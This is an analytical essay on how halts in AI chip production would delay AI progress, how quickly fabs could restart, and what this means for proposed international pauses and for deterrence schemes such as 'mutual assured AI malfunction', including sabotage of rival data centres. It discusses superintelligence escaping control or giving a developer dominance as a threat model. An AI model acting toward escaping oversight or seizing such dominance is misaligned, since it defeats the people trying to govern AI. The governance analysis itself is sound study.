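Suppose better hardware and better software each triple effective compute every year, for a ninefold increase overall. If hardware growth stops for a year, effective compute only triples. It would normally have reached that level in six months, so the stoppage halves the year's progress (on a logarithmic scale) and delays it by six months. Software would have to improve ninefold that year to avoid any delay.

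More generally, if hardware grows at a rate h and software at a rate s, a freeze of length T causes a delay of

D = T·h/(h + s)

Here h and s are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of software progress from threefold a year for the main stage of training alone to tenfold for the whole process. At tenfold, a one-year freeze sets AI progress back about four months instead of six.

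These estimates are uncertain because researchers can't observe software efficiency directly. They usually infer it from the improvement in ability that growth in training compute doesn't explain. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate that software efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold. A one-year freeze would cause a delay of seven months at the low end of that interval and three months at the high end.

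### Why software progress needs computing power

The formula assumes that software would improve just as fast without new chips. But AI companies find better methods largely by training experimental models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 on the final training of models it released. Epoch AI also found that final training used a small share of this compute at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI suggests that frontier companies need many experiments because they have many plausible directions to explore.

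Whitfill and colleagues describe the dependence with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β)·E^λ

Here, A is software efficiency and E is the compute available for experiments. A larger β means the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster, and a larger λ means extra experiments help more. When E grows steadily, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as E. A rough estimate of that ratio for OpenAI is 0.95.

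If E stops growing, software keeps improving, but more slowly. With both λ and β set to 1, efficiency rises by the same amount each year instead of tripling. Starting from 1, it reaches 2.1 after one year and 3.2 after two, compared with 3 and 9 if E had kept growing. The table compares this case with simpler assumptions and assumes that hardware normally triples every year.

| Software progress during the freeze | Effective compute after one year | Delay from a one-year freeze | Delay from a two-year freeze |
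|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at tenfold a year | 10 instead of 30 | 4 months | 8 months |
| Stays at threefold a year | 3 instead of 9 | 6 months | 12 months |
| Slows because experiments stop growing | 2.1 instead of 9 | 8 months | 18 months |
| Stops at once | 1 instead of 9 | 12 months | 24 months |

The dependence may be stronger than the third row assumes, because some methods help only large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured software progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. If gains like these depend on ever larger training runs, a freeze would also stop much software progress.

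But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to train larger ones, a possibility Cunningham and colleagues raise in an appendix. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work at the current size. Past data can't show whether they would find them, because training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, with no long freeze to study.

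### Forecasts under slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues also applied their model to the abilities of AI agents, which the testing organisation METR measures by time horizon. An agent's time horizon is how long a person would take to do software tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's research and training compute grew at a steady rate. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

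OpenAI's spending forecasts implied that its compute growth would slow from about 2028. With that slowdown, agents would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the old trend implied. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to come after the slowdown begins.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which includes several sizes trained with similar methods. Time horizon rose with training compute much as the model predicted, but the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. If that continues, the delay to week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

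The result changes little when human researchers also contribute to software progress. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, stopping compute growth would eventually cut time-horizon growth by about 90%.

METR's paper on the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted a milder effect, with compute limits slowing time-horizon growth somewhat and more investment in software making up part of the difference. It also predicted that AI would automate much of AI research once agents could handle tasks lasting tens of hours. Whitfill and colleagues exclude that possibility by assuming that experiments, rather than researchers' time, limit progress.

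### Whether AI researchers could make up for missing chips

AI systems that do research could get more out of each chip by choosing better experiments and running them more carefully. How much this helps depends on whether research labour can replace computing power or only complement it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and employees from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity is above 1 if the two can readily replace each other and 0 if neither is any use without more of the other. As chips became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used much more compute per employee.

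The first model estimates an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, so labour could replace a good deal of compute. The second model counts only experiments close to the size of the largest models, which became more expensive as those models grew. Its estimate is indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

The study has only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company kept the same ratio of research compute to training compute throughout. They warn that this could make the second result badly wrong. Even if it is right, research would not stop during a chip freeze. If companies stopped enlarging their models, they could run the same number of large experiments every year on the same chips, but AI researchers couldn't speed the work up much.

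Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in chips or human researchers. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For progress to keep accelerating, they calculate, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive, after a rise of about 16 points on the index since early 2025. That works out at 9% a point, less than the 15% needed, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

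By this estimate, AI could not yet keep its own progress accelerating through a freeze. But the effect of each point is probably rising, so this could change within a few model generations. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour could take over from human researchers, but leaves limits on experimental and training compute to future work. Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct test that would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and labour, but they consider it expensive.

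### Moving chips from users to research

AI companies also use chips to run finished models for customers. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so it could have doubled its research compute if it had stopped serving customers. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and at that pace a doubling takes six months. Moving half of the customer-serving chips to research would increase research compute by half, which equals three and a half months of growth.

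Companies could also take chips from the rest of the economy. Epoch AI's central estimates for the five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About 16 million were in operation worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Many of the other chips ran smaller companies' models or the systems that select posts and advertisements online.

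If all five developers divided their compute as OpenAI did, they used about 3 million H100-equivalents for research. Moving every AI chip in the world to their research would have increased their research compute about fivefold, equal to 14 months of growth at OpenAI's pace. That is an upper limit, since it would require shutting down every AI service.

In a shortage, rented chips could move to the companies with the most revenue, because they could outbid others. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. But xAI, now part of SpaceX, is one of the five leading developers, so the deal did not increase their total compute.

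Moving chips from serving customers to research would also reduce revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that growth helped it secure more compute. A company that closed its products to do more research would soon find it harder to pay for its chips, unless investors or a government covered the loss.

AI agents doing research also increasingly compete with experiments for chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. By October, the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. In a shortage, OpenAI would have to choose between running more AI agents and giving them more compute for experiments.

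### Why falling prices don't measure frontier progress

The price of using AI has fallen much faster than the software estimates above suggest. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

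That figure tracks scores that some model has already reached, so it is weak evidence of how soon a model will do something new. A company can make an existing ability much cheaper without getting closer to the next one. The price reflects newer chips and competition as well as better software. Costs fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until rivals catch up. During a chip shortage, newer hardware would stop lowering costs and scarce chips could push prices up.

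Other measures show a slower fall in prices. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) calculates that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026. The cost of a completed task stopped falling because newer models use more reasoning tokens per task.

If software cut the computing power needed for each request by two-thirds during a chip shortage, companies could serve the same requests with a third of the chips and move the rest to research. But demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year in 2026, and growth at that rate would absorb most or all of the saving unless companies raised prices or turned customers away.

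### Whether the installed chips are enough

One argument that existing chips could still yield large gains is that there are already so many of them. Epoch AI calculates that one company with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. A newer model also doesn't always need a bigger final training run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall" if compute growth slows, because companies can keep developing new models with a fixed amount of compute.

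GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but this does not show that OpenAI could have made the same progress with a fixed supply of chips. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total development, including experiments, probably took more compute than GPT-4.5's, since OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Progress would probably remain fast for the first several months of a freeze, while companies moved chips to research and finished work already under way. It would then slow, because they can move each chip only once and improvements get harder to find without more experiments. AI that could do most research itself might prevent that slowdown, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it can.

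For most recorded accidents, the distinction hardly matters because they delayed the compute stock by only days or weeks. It matters much more for a permanent loss of Taiwan's plants, which would leave the stock about 30 months behind. That estimate assumes the stock normally grows about 2.5-fold a year, slightly slower than the threefold growth in the examples above. If software kept improving threefold a year regardless, AI progress would therefore fall about 14 months behind, slightly less than half the delay in compute. If software progress depended on compute as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the delay would approach the full 30 months.

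Companies will be less able to reallocate chips if the leading developers keep outgrowing the rest of the industry. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and expand a third faster than the world total. Within five years they would use about 80% of it, and a shortage after that would slow their research sooner.

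## What recovery times mean for a pause on AI

If governments stopped AI chip production but kept the fabs in working order, new chips could be on sale again about six to eight months after a decision to restart. Dismantling the fabs would extend that to three to five years, or to a decade or more if the makers of chip machines also closed. Chips already in data centres would be unaffected, so a pause on AI would also need control over those.

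### Three proposals

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work on AI smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

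Fabs could keep making AI chips under this treaty as long as inspectors could track each chip from fabrication to installation. Production would stop wherever inspectors could not do this, and could resume once they could. The two leading countries could also cap yearly output at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest growth. Within 120 days, every group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection.

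In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would also leave the fabs open. It combines production licences and quotas with a global registry of what each fab makes and sells. They compare the quotas to those the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled substances. Governments could raise or lower the quotas as their view of the risk changed.

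For existing chips, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a firmware update that makes a chip stop after a set amount of computation until its owner gets a new licence. They think this could be ready within a year, but warn that a well-resourced owner might bypass it. Tamper-proof hardware would need several years of research.

The AI researcher David Krueger would go much further. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, Krueger (2026) proposes getting rid of both advanced AI chips and the factories that build them. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people to hand over their chips, perhaps well above the market price. They might also monitor people who had worked in the industry, in case any tried to restart it in secret. Krueger prefers this to the mass surveillance he fears governments would turn to if dangerous AI became cheap to build.

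### Why concentration helps inspectors

All three proposals rely on the fact that few companies can make AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that only two or three plants ran the TSMC process behind most AI chips. They consider the supply chain fairly easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret. Inspectors could also tell AI chips from phone chips, for instance by the large amounts of high-bandwidth memory in AI chips.

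A closed fab is easier to check than one with a production limit. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), governments could confirm a shutdown with satellite images and electricity monitoring, while a limit on output or on permitted designs would require inspections inside the fab. Governments would also have to watch for new fabs under construction.

Electricity use would be a less reliable sign of chip production if the closed fab were kept ready to restart. After the 1999 earthquake, TSMC used about a quarter of its normal power before it could make any chips. An idle fab might draw a similar share for years, and inspectors would have to make sure that none of it was being used to make chips.

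Taiwan poses a diplomatic problem because it has most of the important fabs but many countries do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspections through a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Any halt would have to include China's fabs, though leaving them out would undermine it only slowly at first. If the world's stock of AI compute grew 2.5-fold in 2026, from 16 million to about 40 million H100-equivalents, another year of Huawei's output at its 2026 rate would add only about 2%. But with other countries' fabs closed, China would be making nearly all of the world's new AI chips, and those countries would have little reason to keep theirs closed.

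### Breakout time for a fab

Breakout time is how long a party that abandons an agreement needs to regain the ability it gave up. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider it separately for each banned activity, such as making advanced chips or building a secret data centre. They ask how long China or North Korea would need to make a chip as good as an H100 from various starting points, but do not answer the question.

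Past repairs and construction allow a rough estimate of a fab's recovery time. The table gives the time until the first new AI chips are ready for sale, except in the last two rows, which give the time to rebuild full production. The estimates assume that chip designs still exist and that memory and packaging plants are ready when the processors arrive.

| State of the fab | Breakout time | Basis for the estimate |
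|---|---|---|
| Making AI chips under inspection | None | Production never stopped |
| Making only other chips under inspection | 6–7 months | 24–30 weeks from wafer start to sale |
| Idle but maintained | 6–8 months | Restarts after earthquakes and power cuts |
| Idle and unmaintained | 8–19 months | Repairs at Naka in 2011, fitting out of new fabs |
| Dismantled, machine makers still working | 3–5 years | Construction of new fabs |
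| Dismantled, machine makers closed too | A decade or more | History of EUV lithography |

If a fab already makes AI chips, inspection does not by itself delay a government that decides to break the agreement. The government could expel the inspectors and keep the next batch, and its main problem would be installing the chips in data centres. If the agreement allowed the fab to make only phone and computer chips, switching to AI chips would take a full cycle time, plus time for packaging and testing.

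An idle but maintained fab still has clean air, working machines and trained staff. Intact fabs have usually restarted within one to six weeks, which adds little to the 24 to 30 weeks needed to make a chip. Idling a fab therefore gives little more warning of new AI chips than having it make phone chips, and it deprives phone makers of supply.

Restarting a fab that has been idle for years may take longer than six to eight months. These restart times come from fabs that had stopped for days or weeks, and whose engineers had been running the same process just before. After five idle years, many engineers would have left and the rest would be out of practice, so a high share of the first chips might be faulty. Permitting a small production line could preserve the engineers' skills, but it would also shorten the breakout time.

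For a fab left without maintenance, the lower estimate of restart time assumes repairs as fast as those at Renesas's Naka plant after the 2011 earthquake, where production restarted after 12 weeks. The upper estimate assumes the owner must install and test machines as in a new fab, which takes 6 to 12 months. Both estimates could be too low. Naka had plenty of outside help, and its suppliers were still in business. After years without production, some makers of specialty chemicals and spare parts might have closed. Nobody has had to restart a leading-edge fab in those conditions.

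The estimate for a dismantled fab has better evidence behind it, since companies regularly build new fabs. But those companies can buy machines from ASML and call on experienced engineers. Scher and colleagues think a country might need "a decade or more" to build AI infrastructure if governments had decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain.

TSMC's 5 nm chips came 12 to 14 years after ASML's first demonstration machines, which supports that estimate for the newest chips. A second attempt would probably go faster, because people would know which methods worked. A country that had kept older machines could also settle for weaker chips, as Huawei did within three years of losing TSMC. Dismantling only the leading edge would therefore give years of warning rather than decades.

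China would start from working fabs. Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei's 2026 chips average about 60% of an H100's computing power, and its forecast for Huawei's later chips suggests that China is probably less than two years from a chip comparable to the H100. Producing that chip in large numbers would take longer. The record of repairs and new fabs offers no useful comparison for North Korea.

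### The chips already installed

The world's AI computing power would keep growing for months after a halt in production. Chips take 24 to 30 weeks to make, and an orderly shutdown would let fabs finish the wafers in progress. With a nine-month doubling time, computing power would grow by another 53 to 70% after fabs started their last wafers. Governments could prevent this only by scrapping unfinished wafers or stopping the finished chips from reaching data centres.

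After that, the stock would shrink slowly, because most of it is less than two years old. If every chip lasted five years, 85% of the computing power would remain after three years without new chips, and half after a little over four.

Closing every fab in the world would not prevent large training runs, because the remaining chips would be more than enough for them. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ calculations. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100s would reach it in a little over a day. The limit is deliberately low, and a run that crossed it would still fall far short of creating a superintelligence.

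Scher and colleagues argue that searching for old chips is necessary even though new ones soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Adding other chips doesn't reduce that number. If production stopped, the old chips would be the whole stock.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that locating the large ones would take days or weeks. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing, and any chips they could not check would have to stay switched off. The inspectors would need to remain on site, because switching chips back on takes far less time than restarting a fab.

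The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a similar search in a scenario where the United States and China share control of new chips and move existing ones to data centres that both can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimates that each side could locate 98.5% of the other's chips, and that a secret programme using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If chips last about five years, the programme's chips would wear out before then. It would have to obtain new ones secretly, which is much harder when fabs are closed or inspected.

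Governments could instead destroy the existing chips. The world's fabs would need about 13 months at their pre-halt rate of production to replace that computing power. Rebuilding the whole stock would therefore take 19 to 21 months if the fabs had been idle but maintained, and four to six years if they had been dismantled. A country acting alone would have only some of those fabs, so it would take longer to rebuild the whole stock, but it might need only a small part of it.

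Destroying most chips would make any hidden ones more valuable. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100s is far less than 1% of today's stock of AI chips and gives its owner little advantage over companies with millions of chips. If nobody else had any, the same cluster could be the most powerful in the world.

### Hard to break or easy to lift

The measures that would slow down a cheating government would also slow down an agreed restart. If researchers found a way to make advanced AI safe, or if the original fears proved wrong, maintained fabs could produce new chips within a year. If the fabs had been dismantled, new chips would take several years, including those for phones and computers.

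Scher and colleagues decided that longer breakout times were not clearly worth the loss of AI chips and their uses. They expect strong verification and enforcement to be enough. That judgement depends on how quickly other governments could detect a violation and respond with sanctions or the more forceful means that deterrence proposals consider. If governments needed a year, a fab that could deliver chips in seven months would not give them enough time.

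The time available also shrinks if computing power keeps growing during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals that stop improving their AI while their compute doubles every six months. At the start, the weaker rival would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years, with 16 times as much compute, it would need only 5.7 months.

In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive to be worthwhile once that time falls below 6.9 months, which happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to nearly 32 months. Gan chose the numbers as an illustration, so they don't predict how long a real pause would last. But the example gives a reason to limit chip production even when inspectors can see every chip, because without new chips the rival's compute would stop growing.

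Compute growth during a pause would also affect what happens when the pause ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that resumes work with more compute than it had before and so makes up part of the lost time. In the model, an early pause can reduce the total risk because the developer later passes through dangerous levels of ability more quickly. But if the danger rises more than proportionally with the speed of progress, catching up could make the pause harmful. Stopping chip production would largely prevent developers from catching up.

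A 12-month halt would cause a lasting delay in AI compute only if companies also stopped building fabs and buying machines. Otherwise, most of the delay would disappear within a year of the restart.

This makes the trade in machines as important as the trade in chips. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, members could normally sell each other AI chips, but the United States and China would both have to approve sales of the machines that make them. A machine can make chips for many years, while each chip is useful for only a few. Scher and colleagues were particularly concerned that a country might join the agreement, build up its own supply chain and then withdraw.

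An agreed restart could still be faster than a breakout, because no country has the whole supply chain. Taiwan's fabs depend on ASML for servicing, and TSMC's fab in Arizona still sends many of its chips to Asia for packaging. In an agreed restart, each fab would get the help it needed from other countries, while a country that broke the agreement would have to do without it. Keeping the fabs maintained but spread across several countries would therefore ease the trade-off, although this advantage will shrink as the United States and China build more complete supply chains.

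How long a halt could last depends mainly on politics. Scher and colleagues want one that could continue for decades if necessary. Astral Codex Ten doubts that any agreement would survive that long, noting that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years and that the last US-Russian treaty on strategic weapons expired in 2026. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant guessed that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could buy 15 to 30 years, but gave no calculation. Closing fabs cannot make an agreement last, but it would delay the return of chip production if the agreement collapsed.

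### The cost to other chip users

Closing the leading-edge fabs would also stop production of many phone and computer chips. TSMC planned to use 437,000 of its 3 nm wafers for phones in 2026. If a wafer holds about 600 phone processors, that is roughly 260 million processors, before subtracting faulty ones. Phone makers could return to older processes, but those production lines could not take on all the extra chips at once, and each chip would need a new physical design.

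Krueger thinks most people would hardly notice the loss, because phones and laptops have improved little in recent years. That may be true of the quality of each device, but it doesn't show that older fabs could make enough of them. Hospitals, banks and scientific instruments also depend on chips, so a halt that went beyond AI chips would need exemptions, and each exemption would keep some fabs and skilled engineers at work.

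Letting the fabs make phone and computer chips seems safe for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project's plan that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, which is too many for anyone to link in secret. Making these chips will become less safe if people buy many more devices or if better software reduces the computing power that training needs.

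This option gives almost as much warning as an idle fab and harms other chip users much less. But inspectors must be inside the fab all the time to see what it is making. Closing the fab makes sense mainly where a government refuses to let them in, which is also when Scher and colleagues would halt production.

### Whether chip production matters that much

Some critics of chip policy think controlling chip production has little influence on AI. New fabs take years to build, so if dangerous AI arrives within two or three years, the fabs that will supply it already exist. If it arrives much later, other countries will have had time to build their own. Buyers can also smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and the economic gains from AI go to the people who use it, wherever the chips are made.

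Fabs take a long time to build, which is a good reason to doubt that subsidies for new ones will soon decide who leads in AI. Building times matter much less for a halt in chip production, because stopping a fab is quick. Once the last chips had left the production line, each further year without new ones would leave the world with about 60% less computing power than it would otherwise have had. But if dangerous AI were only six months away, a production halt would come too late, and only control over existing chips could help.

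Smuggling is a bigger problem for a pause than for ordinary export controls. Huawei's output is still less than 4% of Nvidia's, even with the dies it obtained from TSMC in breach of US rules. That is a success for a country that only wants to stay ahead of a rival. A pause would have to be stricter, because a few per cent of today's production is hundreds of thousands of chips a year, and a single secret project might need no more than that.

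The argument about who gains from AI concerns economic competition rather than a pause. A pause tries to prevent the training of more dangerous models, and existing models could keep running on monitored chips. The critics' argument about the long run is stronger. If China makes large numbers of chips with its own EUV machines by the late 2030s or early 2040s, as the AI Futures Project has forecast, governments will no longer be able to control the supply of advanced chips through ASML and TSMC alone, and inspectors will have to cover a second supply chain. Krueger likewise expects dismantling to become less effective the longer governments wait, because the technology will have spread and more chips will be in use.

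## What recovery times mean for deterrence

A threat to disable a rival's AI infrastructure deters only if the damage would outlast the advantage the rival hopes to gain. Developers could probably make up for a lost training run or data centre within weeks or months, too soon to stop a determined rival unless the attacker could strike repeatedly. Replacing Taiwan's chip plants would take years, but losing them would slow AI only gradually and would also hurt the country that made the threat.

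### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal of this kind is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore have reason to disable the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would have less reason to start one.

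The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can still destroy the other after being attacked. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the nuclear case as a formula. A first strike pays only if its value V exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)·H)/π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the other side, H is the harm from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the investment required. When retaliation is nearly certain, π is close to zero and no realistic gain is worth the risk. A race to human-level AI lacks this safeguard, because in the model the loser can no longer retaliate once the winner has the technology.

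MAIM therefore has to work before the race is over. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare it to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. Responses would escalate from espionage to covert interference, then to open interference, and finally to wider hostilities. Governments would tell each other in advance what might trigger each step. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would hold off superintelligence for "some years", until governments could verify each other's restraint.

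### Training runs, data centres and chip plants

Losing a training run would delay a developer the least. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers can restart a run or go back to the last good version of the model. Even a complete loss might be bearable. Final training took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so repeating all of it would have used about five weeks' worth of that compute.

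A data centre takes longer to replace, but its loss matters much more to its owner than to the world. If the world's compute stock reaches 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, losing a site with 300,000 would set the world back about three days. The five leading developers averaged 1.2 million each at the end of 2025. For a developer of that size, the same loss would cancel about two and a half months of growth at OpenAI's recent pace, unless it could rent chips elsewhere.

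Hendrycks and Khoja write that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips "for months or years". Past accidents suggest a delay of months if a single plant were badly damaged, and construction times suggest a delay of years if Taiwan lost all of its plants.

| What the rival loses | Time to replace it | When its AI work suffers | Cost to the attacking state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run | Weeks | At once | Similar interference in return |
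| A data centre | Six to eight months of repairs, less if it can rent chips | At once | Open conflict, with its own data centres at risk |
| One large chip plant | Three to seven months | Months later | Conflict with the host country, fewer chips for its own companies |
| All of Taiwan's chip plants | Three to seven years | Months later, then for years | A possible world recession, fewer chips for its own companies |

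The losses that take longest to repair are also the slowest to affect AI, because the chips already in data centres keep working. A rival a few months away from superintelligence could therefore finish its project without any new chips. A threat to chip production could matter only if the race were still years from ending.

MIRI therefore suggests setting the threshold for intervention much earlier, at advanced chip fabrication or the concentration of chips in data centres. Other governments could monitor these more easily than a model's abilities. But they would have to act long before anyone could show that a particular project was dangerous, and some of AI's benefits would arrive later.

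### Data centres damaged in the 2026 Iran war

The war that cut off Qatar's helium also damaged data centres. In early March 2026, drones struck two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close by damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* describes structural damage, power disruptions and water damage from firefighting.

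Cloud companies divide each region into separate sites that back each other up. The strikes disabled two of the three sites in the Emirates at once, so the usual backup plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

At the end of April, two months after the strikes, Amazon's status page still listed 37 disrupted services in the Emirates, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported in May that full recovery could take nearly half a year. That implies a recovery time of about six months if the estimate runs from the strikes, or about eight if it runs from May.

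Customers did not have to wait for the repairs. By 3 March Amazon was advising them to back up their data and move their work to the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region. On 30 April it was still urging them to move whatever they could reach and restore the rest from remote backups, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Some customers had evidently not finished moving after two months, though public reports don't give a number. Others may not have needed to move, since some work continued normally in the Emirates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

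These strikes did not test MAIM, because Iran gave no ultimatum about an AI project and said it had targeted the Bahrain site to learn how such centres supported its enemy's military and intelligence work. Most cloud customers also need only a small part of a data centre, whereas a company training a leading model needs many thousands of linked chips, and few clusters of that size are idle. Such a company would probably find it harder to move than an ordinary customer did, though it could also pay more to displace someone else.

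### How long the damage has to last

Suppose that a rival leads by L months, and that each successful attack delays the rival's AI progress by D months more than it delays the attacker's own. The first attack works. After each recovery the attacker tries again, succeeds with probability p, and gives up after the first failure. The expected total delay is D + pD + p²D + …, which equals D/(1 − p). On average, the attacks cancel the lead if

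D/(1 − p) ≥ L, or p ≥ 1 − D/L

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) put China about six months behind the United States. If each successful attack causes a two-month delay, cancelling that lead takes three successes. For the expected delay to reach six months, p, the chance that one success is followed by another, must be at least two-thirds. If p is only 50%, the expected delay is four months, and the chance of two more successes after the first is 25%. Even when p is two-thirds, the attacker would fail to cancel the lead more often than not, because a few long runs of successful attacks raise the average delay. A 90% chance of cancelling the lead would require p to be about 95%.

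An attacker is unlikely to succeed repeatedly on that scale, since its rival would improve security after each attack and might retaliate. But if the whole project depended on one site that took six months to repair, a single attack could be enough. MAIM therefore works best while AI projects remain concentrated, visible and hard to move.

Cancelling the lead might still not deter the rival from trying. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a government would lose about as much by giving in to the threat as by being attacked, since it loses its project either way, so it may as well take the chance. The nuclear formula shows that this objection is strong. If the only punishment is the loss of the project, H is zero, and a bid for superintelligence is worthwhile if success is worth more than I/π. In the example with p at 50%,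 the rival keeps its lead 75% of the time. A $100 billion project would then be worthwhile if superintelligence were worth more than $133 billion, and a government that expected lasting dominance would value it at far more than that.

MIRI likewise concludes that delay alone is too weak a threat, and that MAIM would probably have to rely on wider punishment, which is more likely to lead to war. In the simulation exercises the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both continued at a slower pace.

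Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a rival that races anyway. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it also refused inspections, it would reveal its intentions. These benefits are real, but they amount to slowing a rival, a more modest aim than deterring one.

### Objections to MAIM

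An attack on a data centre could start a much larger war. Wildeford and Delaney note that 2018 US nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so fear of escalation might deter the would-be attacker instead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps and inspections would reduce it.

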